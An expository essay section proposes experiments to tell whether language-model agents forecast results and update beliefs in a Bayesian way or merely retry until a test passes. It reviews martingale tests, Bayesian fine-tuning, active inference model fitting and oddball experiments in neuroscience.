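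## Experiments that could separate analogy from mechanism

An agent may succeed because it forecasts results, because it tracks how likely its work is to be right, or because it keeps trying until an attempt passes. We can't tell which from its success rate. Showing that its choices were Bayes-optimal doesn't help much either, because almost any sensible behaviour is optimal under some prior and some measure of loss.

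### Why optimal behaviour proves so little

A decision rule specifies an action for every possible observation. It is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. The complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, states that, under mild conditions, every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior or is a limit of Bayes-optimal rules. Anyone who follows an admissible rule therefore acts as if she had a prior and updated it, whether or not she did.

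A plain retry loop commits a patch if the test passes and rewrites it if the test fails. Suppose it uses the unreliable test from earlier, which fails on 40% of right patches and 60% of wrong ones. The loop then makes the same choices as a Bayesian agent that starts with a probability of 0.7 that the patch is right and considers committing a wrong patch twice as bad as rewriting a right one. After a failure, the agent's probability is 0.61, and it rewrites because the expected loss is 0.61 for rewriting and 0.78 for committing. After a pass, its probability is 0.78, and it commits because the expected loss is 0.44 for committing and 0.78 for rewriting. An agent that starts at 0.5 and considers the two mistakes equally bad would also make the same choices. Nobody could tell from the loop's choices that its program contains no prior and no loss.

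Friston and his collaborators often cite the theorem when they model psychiatric patients, because it lets them describe unusual choices as optimal under unusual priors. The same flexibility makes a Bayesian model's fit to an agent's behaviour weak evidence about how the agent works.

An experimenter can get around this in two ways. One is to fix the prior, the reliability of the evidence and the losses before the agent acts, as Dutta and colleagues did by giving their perfect player a known table of items. The other is to change the component thought to produce the behaviour and see whether the behaviour changes too. Hayes argues for such interventions because a network can succeed through brittle shortcuts, and a network that fails may still have informative internal states.

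### Five designs

A simple experiment could test all four combinations of forecast and result. An agent has to add a feature to a program and starts by running a new test for that feature. In half the runs, the task description says that a colleague has already written the feature, so the agent should expect the test to pass. In the other half, nobody has written it, so the agent should expect the test to fail. The experimenter independently controls whether the test passes and measures how often the agent investigates the result before going on.

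If a test passed before anyone had written the feature, a predictive agent would investigate, but it would treat a failure as routine. A plain retry loop would accept every pass and rewrite the code after every failure. If the true rates of investigation after unexpected and expected passes were 40% and 20%, the experimenter would need about 80 runs with each kind of pass for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The agent doesn't have to state a forecast, and this is useful because stating one might make it more careful. But language models are trained on a lot of advice about writing tests first, so an agent might investigate out of habit. An invented environment with unfamiliar rules would make that less likely.

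A second experiment alters the agent's forecasts. The agent writes down what it expects from each tool call, and the experimenter leaves the forecast alone, deletes it, rewords it or replaces it with one from another task. In some calls, the tool also returns a plausible wrong value, like those Kraishan's agents often missed. If the agent compares results with its forecasts, deleting them should make it miss more wrong values, and replacing them should also make it question correct ones. The most telling version uses a forecast that matches the wrong value, which should make a predictive agent less likely to question that value. A plain retry loop would do equally well in every condition. The reworded forecasts show how much of any effect comes from editing the text itself. But an agent could keep a forecast in its activations after the written one is deleted, so a negative result would only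 show that it doesn't use the written version.

The third experiment varies the reliability of the test that serves as the verifier. The agent sees patches, 70% of which are right, and loses one point for committing a wrong patch or rewriting a right one. Because the agent might not believe a stated accuracy figure, it first estimates the test's accuracy from 50 practice patches, for which it learns whether each patch was actually right. If the test is 80% accurate, this estimate has a standard error of about six percentage points. The table shows what should happen after a patch fails the test, assuming the test is equally accurate on right and wrong patches.

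| Test accuracy | Probability that the patch is right | Bayesian agent | Plain retry loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | keeps it | rewrites it |
| 50% | 0.70 | keeps it | rewrites it |
| 60% | 0.61 | keeps it | rewrites it |
| 80% | 0.37 | rewrites it | rewrites it |
| 95% | 0.11 | rewrites it | rewrites it |

The test that is usually wrong is the most informative, because its failures should make the agent more confident in the patch. An agent that has only learned to discount failures from poor tests would not become more confident. The experimenter can also ask the agent for probabilities and plot the change in log odds against the log likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule gives a slope of 1, and an agent that ignores reliability gives a slope of 0 across tests. Yang and colleagues' agents were close to the second pattern, since they largely ignored the reliability labels on search results.

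Sham feedback can test whether the content of test results matters. One agent gets real results for its patches. A second agent, on the same task, gets the first agent's results instead of its own. It sees the same number of failures in the same format, but those failures don't depend on what it wrote. Psychologists call this a yoked control. A third agent is only told to try again. If all three improve equally, the benefit comes from having another attempt.

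An agent that estimates the reliability of its sources should also start to distrust the sham reports. It could check them quickly by submitting an empty file. Suppose a real test would fail an empty file 99% of the time, while the sham test passes any file 70% of the time. A single pass is 70 times as likely from the sham test as from the real one. A plain retry loop would never submit the empty file and would keep rewriting after every reported failure.

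The last design compares the loop with repeated sampling that uses the same amount of compute, a comparison missing from the Leni measurements. If one attempt succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of four independent attempts succeeds 76% of the time. A loop that reaches 76% in four rounds has gained nothing from its feedback. Both methods must use the same verifier to decide when to stop, and the compute total must include the verifier's checks.

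A loop's later rounds need to be compared with repeated sampling, not just with its earlier rounds, because the tasks that remain are harder on average. Suppose half the tasks have a success rate of 50% per attempt and the other half 10%. Fresh attempts without feedback would succeed 30% of the time in the first round but only 24% in the second, so a loop that stayed at 30% would be learning something from its failures. But beating repeated sampling or sham feedback only shows that an agent uses its feedback, which an agent with nothing except goal errors can also do. Evidence for forecasts or beliefs has to come from the first three designs.

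### Do models' predictions fit any prior?

Some tests of Bayesian reasoning don't depend on knowing the agent's prior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used one that applies when the order of the observations carries no information, as with repeated tosses of the same coin. In such cases, a Bayesian's predictions satisfy the martingale property:

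p(next observation = z | data) = p(k-th observation from now = z | data)

An experimenter can estimate the right-hand side by having a language model generate the observations in between, recording its forecast after them, and averaging over many runs. Suppose a Bayesian with a uniform prior over a coin's bias has seen 15 heads in 50 tosses. She gives the next toss a 16/52 chance of heads, or 0.308. If she imagines that toss landing heads, her forecast for the one after it rises to 17/53, and if she imagines tails, it falls to 16/53. Weighted by their probabilities, these forecasts average 0.308 again. Imagining data gives her no new information, so it shouldn't change her forecast on average.

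Falck and colleagues give the example of a company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial and asks a model to generate the rest, so it can decide whether to stop early. If the generated results shift the model's predictions in a consistent direction, the company is acting on evidence that doesn't exist.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4. After seeing 50 coin tosses, most of the models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian when they generated 25 more, but departures were more frequent when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a simple task about symptoms and disease. The researchers conclude that the models' learning from examples is not Bayesian, but they acknowledge that long runs are a harsh test. A model with only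 a 1% chance of straying from Bayesian prediction at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps.

Exchangeability is a stricter requirement than the martingale property. It means that every ordering of the same observations has the same probability. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite sequence is exchangeable exactly when some Bayesian model with a hidden parameter could have produced the predictions. If a model assigns different probabilities to different orderings, it isn't an exact Bayesian of this kind under any prior. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) proves that passing the martingale test doesn't guarantee exchangeability. Suppose an estimate starts at 1/2 and moves up for heads and down for tails, by 1/8 after the first toss of a fair coin and by 1/16 after the second. Its expected change is always zero, but it ends at 9/16 after heads then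 tails and at 7/16 after tails then heads. Falck and colleagues tested the martingale property directly but tested the effect of order only indirectly.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction, and ask how much accuracy the models lose. After 256 observations of a binary outcome, the forecasts of the Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had an average surprisal only 0.020 and 0.011 bits above the exact Bayesian's. (The forecasts were mixed with 1% of a uniform forecast to avoid extreme penalties.) With that much data, simply predicting the observed frequency works almost as well as Bayes' rule, so they also compared the models with that simpler rule. The models were closer to the Bayesian, particularly after only a few observations, when the two rules differ most.

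Both papers can be right, because a large order effect may add little surprisal. Suppose the correct probability that a patch works is 0.7, and a model's forecast is 0.6 or 0.8 depending on the order in which it reads the test results. Its average surprisal is only 0.036 bits above the minimum. But if the agent commits patches when the forecast is above 0.75, the order determines whether it commits this one. Chlon and colleagues prove that averaging a model's forecasts over orderings never increases its expected surprisal relative to using a random order, so an agent designer could reduce the problem by presenting the evidence in several orders and averaging the forecasts.

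Later authors have mostly accepted the negative result. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) finds no consistent evidence that models make coherent predictions in practice, and warns that a simulated survey participant's answers may depend on which participants the model simulated earlier. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to a model's successive answers to one question, which is closer to what happens when an agent rereads its own work.

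He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for predictable changes during reasoning. A second model read each step and rated how strongly the text supported a claim. The score is the slope β₁ in

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × belief before the change

A score of 0.1 means that a belief starting at 0.8 moves, on average, 0.06 further upwards in one step than a belief starting at 0.2. With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts of world events and 0.103 for debates about values. Telling the models to think critically barely changed the average, which was 0.072 compared with 0.075 without instructions. On the forecasting questions, higher scores were associated with less accurate predictions.

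The score is hard to interpret as a measure of belief, because an essay that starts cautiously and ends firmly would get a positive score even if the model had been sure all along. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* warns that noisy estimates of belief also bias the slope. If the errors at successive steps are independent, they lower the slope, because an initial estimate that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one. Such noise would hide rather than create the pattern that He and colleagues found.

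The martingale test is also harder to interpret when agents receive real evidence. An agent that starts out overconfident, as Kaddour and colleagues' agents did, will mostly revise downwards even if every revision follows Bayes' rule. A failed test is then useful evidence of a bad prior, but not of faulty updating. Falck and colleagues avoid this problem by having the models generate their own data.

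The biochemical study also uses a measure from economics that compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty they remove. For a probability p, uncertainty is p(1 − p), and movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. For a Bayesian with an accurate prior, movement equals the reduction in uncertainty on average. An agent that starts at 0.7, drops to 0 after a failed test and jumps to 1 after a pass has a movement of 1.49 but removes only 0.21 of uncertainty. An experimenter could apply the measure to many recorded runs without knowing how reliable each test is.

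### Teaching a model to update

If language models don't update coherently by default, training may help. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend one of three flights to a simulated traveller, who then revealed the right choice. Over five rounds, a model could infer how much the traveller cared about price, duration, stops and departure time. There were only 624 possible travellers, so the exact Bayesian answer was easy to calculate.

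They trained some copies of each model on the traveller's actual choices and others on an exact Bayesian assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds. The table gives accuracy on new flights after one round and after five.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
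| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

The Bayesian assistant's accuracy rose from 58% to 81%. The untrained models scored barely above the 33% expected from guessing and learned almost nothing after the first round. Giving them 30 rounds or asking them to reason step by step didn't help much. Models learned more from the assistant's educated guesses than from correct answers, probably because a guess depends only on evidence the model has also seen. The trained models' skill carried over to recommending hotels and to shopping on a website with real products.

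*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) then examined the internals of these models. This study comes closest to the combination of fixed standards and interventions described above. The Gemma model trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the exact Bayesian assistant in 84% of cases, and the one trained on right answers in 69%. Neither shuffling the earlier rounds nor making one of the traveller's choices random significantly changed agreement for either model, but making three choices random lowered it, as expected.

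To test whether the models used their beliefs, Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged the activations for travellers with a known preference, such as a liking for cheap flights, and blended the result into the model's activations for another traveller. They scored whether the recommendation changed when the new belief implied it should and stayed the same otherwise, weighting both kinds of case equally so that chance was 0.50. The Bayesian-trained model scored 0.77 and the answer-trained model 0.52. A random vector of the same size hardly changed the recommendations, so disturbing the network did not by itself produce the effect.

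The answer-trained model's activations contained useful beliefs. When the researchers decoded these beliefs and put them into the exact formula for choosing a flight, agreement with the Bayesian assistant rose from 69% to 78%. The same procedure added only two percentage points for the Bayesian-trained model, which already used nearly all of what could be decoded.

Even the better model may not update a belief round by round. When Tsvilodub and colleagues restricted which parts of the conversation it could draw on, agreement fell to 68% if it had to combine all the evidence at once and to 56% if it had to pass a running belief from one round to the next. The larger drop in the second case suggests that the model relies more on going back over the whole conversation, although neither restriction matches how it normally works. Its results are fairly close to Bayesian, but the experiment leaves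 open how it computes them.

### Fitting rival models to an agent's choices

Most deployed agents don't allow this kind of access, but their choices are on record. A researcher can specify several models of how an agent might decide, calculate how probable the recorded choices are under each model, and compare the results.

Suppose an agent has seen 50 failures of a reliable test and 50 of an unreliable one, and rewrote its patch after 45 of the first and 20 of the second. A retry model with one rewriting rate for both tests gives these choices a log probability of −64.7. A model with a separate rate for each test gives −49.9. The BIC, a common criterion for comparing models, subtracts 2.3 here for the extra parameter, so the second model still scores much higher. This shows only that the agent treats the tests differently. It may have a rule such as "ignore the slow test", which would fit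 equally well. A stronger comparison would be to fit a Bayesian model to these two tests and use it to predict the rewriting rate for a third test with a different reliability.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that makes such comparisons easier. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. A player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then has to name the biased one. The best strategy is to always press the button most likely to be biased, which identifies the biased button in 67.8% of games. A player who presses the same button repeatedly might just be persisting, so the game sometimes covers up buttons. When the most likely button is covered, a player who has beliefs about how likely each button is to be biased should move to the second most likely, which a merely persistent player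 has no reason to prefer.

People succeeded in about 61% of games, about as often as the best language models. Success rates alone don't show whether players failed because they collected poor evidence or because they drew poor conclusions from it. Guiomar and colleagues therefore calculated how well each player would have done by drawing the best conclusion from the evidence they had collected. Every model was worse than people at choosing which buttons to press for evidence. Longer reasoning reduced the models' losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced their losses from poor button choices by only 3.0.

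*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) also suggests that success on a task is weak evidence of the process behind it. Most of the models it tested did better than people on standard decision tasks, but the parameters that best fitted their choices were very different from people's.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), including Friston, propose in *Active Inference* using Friston's theory to measure agency in AI systems. Psychiatrists already fit active inference models to patients' choices to see which parameters account for their symptoms, and Wilson and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI. They treat a system as an agent if it acts on beliefs and desires, it does so rationally, and an observer can trace its actions to those internal states.

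Their example is a simulated maze with cheese on one side, an electric shock on the other and a cue that reveals which is which. They measure agency by empowerment, the maximum information that an agent's choice of action can carry about what it observes next. At the start, two of the agent's three actions, going left and going right, have the same expected results, so it effectively has two options, or 1 bit. Once it enters either side, it is trapped and has 0 bits. If it visits the cue first, all three actions have distinct results, which gives log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits.

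This simulation shows how the measure works, but the researchers set the agent's beliefs by hand and didn't fit the model to the choices of any existing AI system. The result also depends on how the modeller describes the maze. Wilson and colleagues report that in a standard software version of the maze, which also records the agent's position, empowerment is at its maximum from the start.

The proposal runs into the problem raised by the complete class theorem. When an active inference agent behaves oddly, Wilson and colleagues attribute the behavior to its beliefs, preferences or model assumptions, never to its decision rule. An agent that skipped the cue might be mistaken about the maze, or might prefer repeated observations. With that much freedom, the method can describe a plain retry loop as an agent with unusual preferences. A test for agency would have to compare the active inference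 model with a model of a retry loop on how well each predicts choices that neither was fitted to.

Fitted parameters may also be meaningless. The standard check is parameter recovery, in which a researcher simulates an agent with known parameters, fits the model to its choices, and sees whether the fit returns the original values. In *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*, Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues (2025) did this for an active inference model of people choosing between gambles. In the full version, only one parameter had a correlation above 0.6 between its true and recovered values. A researcher who fitted this model to a person's choices could therefore report a high sensitivity to surprise that was only noise.

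Adding reaction times to the data raised the correlation above 0.9 for the parameters that control forgetting and sensitivity to surprise, but did little to help distinguish the variants of the model. When the researchers simulated the full version, the fitting procedure often identified it as a simpler one. On data from 23 people, active inference fitted better than reinforcement learning by two standard criteria, but the best variant depended on which criterion was used. An AI agent has no comparable reaction time, although the length of its reasoning might serve a similar purpose.

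*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) found that copies of one language model had almost identical parameters, so correlations across copies meant little, whereas people varied enough to make such correlations informative. The study also had the winning models generate new choices and checked whether these resembled the real ones. This check is useful because a bad model can still win a comparison if the others are worse.

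### Prediction or adaptation in the brain

Neuroscientists have long had trouble separating prediction from simpler mechanisms. The brain usually responds less to a stimulus it has just encountered. In predictive coding, this is because the stimulus was expected and produced little prediction error. But neurons also adapt, which means they respond less to an input for a while after responding to it, and this requires no prediction. In the usual oddball experiment, a person hears several identical tones and then a different one. The last tone is unexpected, but it also stimulates neurons that haven't adapted, so both explanations account for a strong response.

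The local-global oddball experiment separates prediction error from adaptation. The experimenter repeats the tone sequence A A A B until the final B is expected, and then plays A A A A. The last A breaks the pattern but repeats the tone before it, so the neural response to it should be strong if it reflects prediction error and weak if it reflects adaptation.

Jacob Westerberg, Yihan Xiong and colleagues ran a visual version while recording from individual neurons in mice and monkeys. Simple oddballs produced strong responses that passed forward through the visual cortex, as predictive coding requires. Violations of the longer pattern produced weak responses, which were absent from most visual areas and clearer in the prefrontal cortex. Much of what looked like prediction error in the visual areas may therefore have been adaptation.

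Other experiments are harder to explain that way. In 2012 Georg Keller and colleagues put mice on a treadmill that controlled a virtual corridor. Some neurons in the visual cortex responded strongly when the corridor stopped while the mouse kept running, and much less when the mouse only watched a similar stop. His group later raised mice whose running had no connection to what they saw, and found weaker responses to such mismatches. This suggests that mice normally learn to predict how their own movement changes what they see. These results are compatible with the earlier ones if the visual cortex predicts the consequences of running but not an arbitrary rule about sequences.

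*Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature* (Nejat, Maier and colleagues, 2026) reports how ten language models scored 31 papers for agreement with three claims: that predictions suppress responses, that errors travel forward, and that this happens throughout the brain. All three claims had positive average scores, though the third had the lowest, and all three scored lower for violations of longer patterns than for simple oddballs. The paper by Westerberg and his colleagues was the clear outlier. These scores shouldn't count as a vote on the theory, because the papers closest to the consensus included theoretical ones, such as Friston's from 2010, that agree with the claims they helped to introduce.

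Whether such results could refute predictive coding depends on how much the theory specifies. Nejat and colleagues describe a range of versions, from an abstract principle of inference to specific circuits in which cells in the upper layers of the cortex signal errors through fast rhythms and cells in deeper layers signal predictions through slower ones. A recording can contradict the specific versions but not the abstract principle, which is compatible with many circuits.

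Precision makes the theory even more flexible. If a response equals precision times error, an expected stimulus with an error of 0.5 and a precision of 2 produces a response of 1.0, while a surprising one with an error of 3 and a precision of 0.2 produces only 0.6. A researcher who estimates precision after seeing the data can therefore explain either a stronger or a weaker response to surprise. For the theory to make a prediction that could fail, she must measure or set precision separately, for example by adding a known amount of noise to the image. The same problem arises if she infers how much an agent trusts a test from how it reacts to that test.

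An agent can also appear to predict an error message when it has only stopped reacting to something that fills its context. The local-global design would help here too. Suppose a suite of four tests gives pass, pass, pass, fail on 20 builds in a row, because the last test covers a feature that nobody has written. On the next build all four pass, though the feature still doesn't exist. In a control condition, the agent first sees the same 60 passes and 20 failures in random order. A simple learner that starts with no preference would give the final pass a probability of about 1/22 in the first condition and about 3/4 in the control. The surprisals are 3.1 and 0.3 nats. An agent that only becomes used to passes should react the same way in both conditions. A predictive agent should investigate much more often in the first, and a plain retry loop would report success in both.
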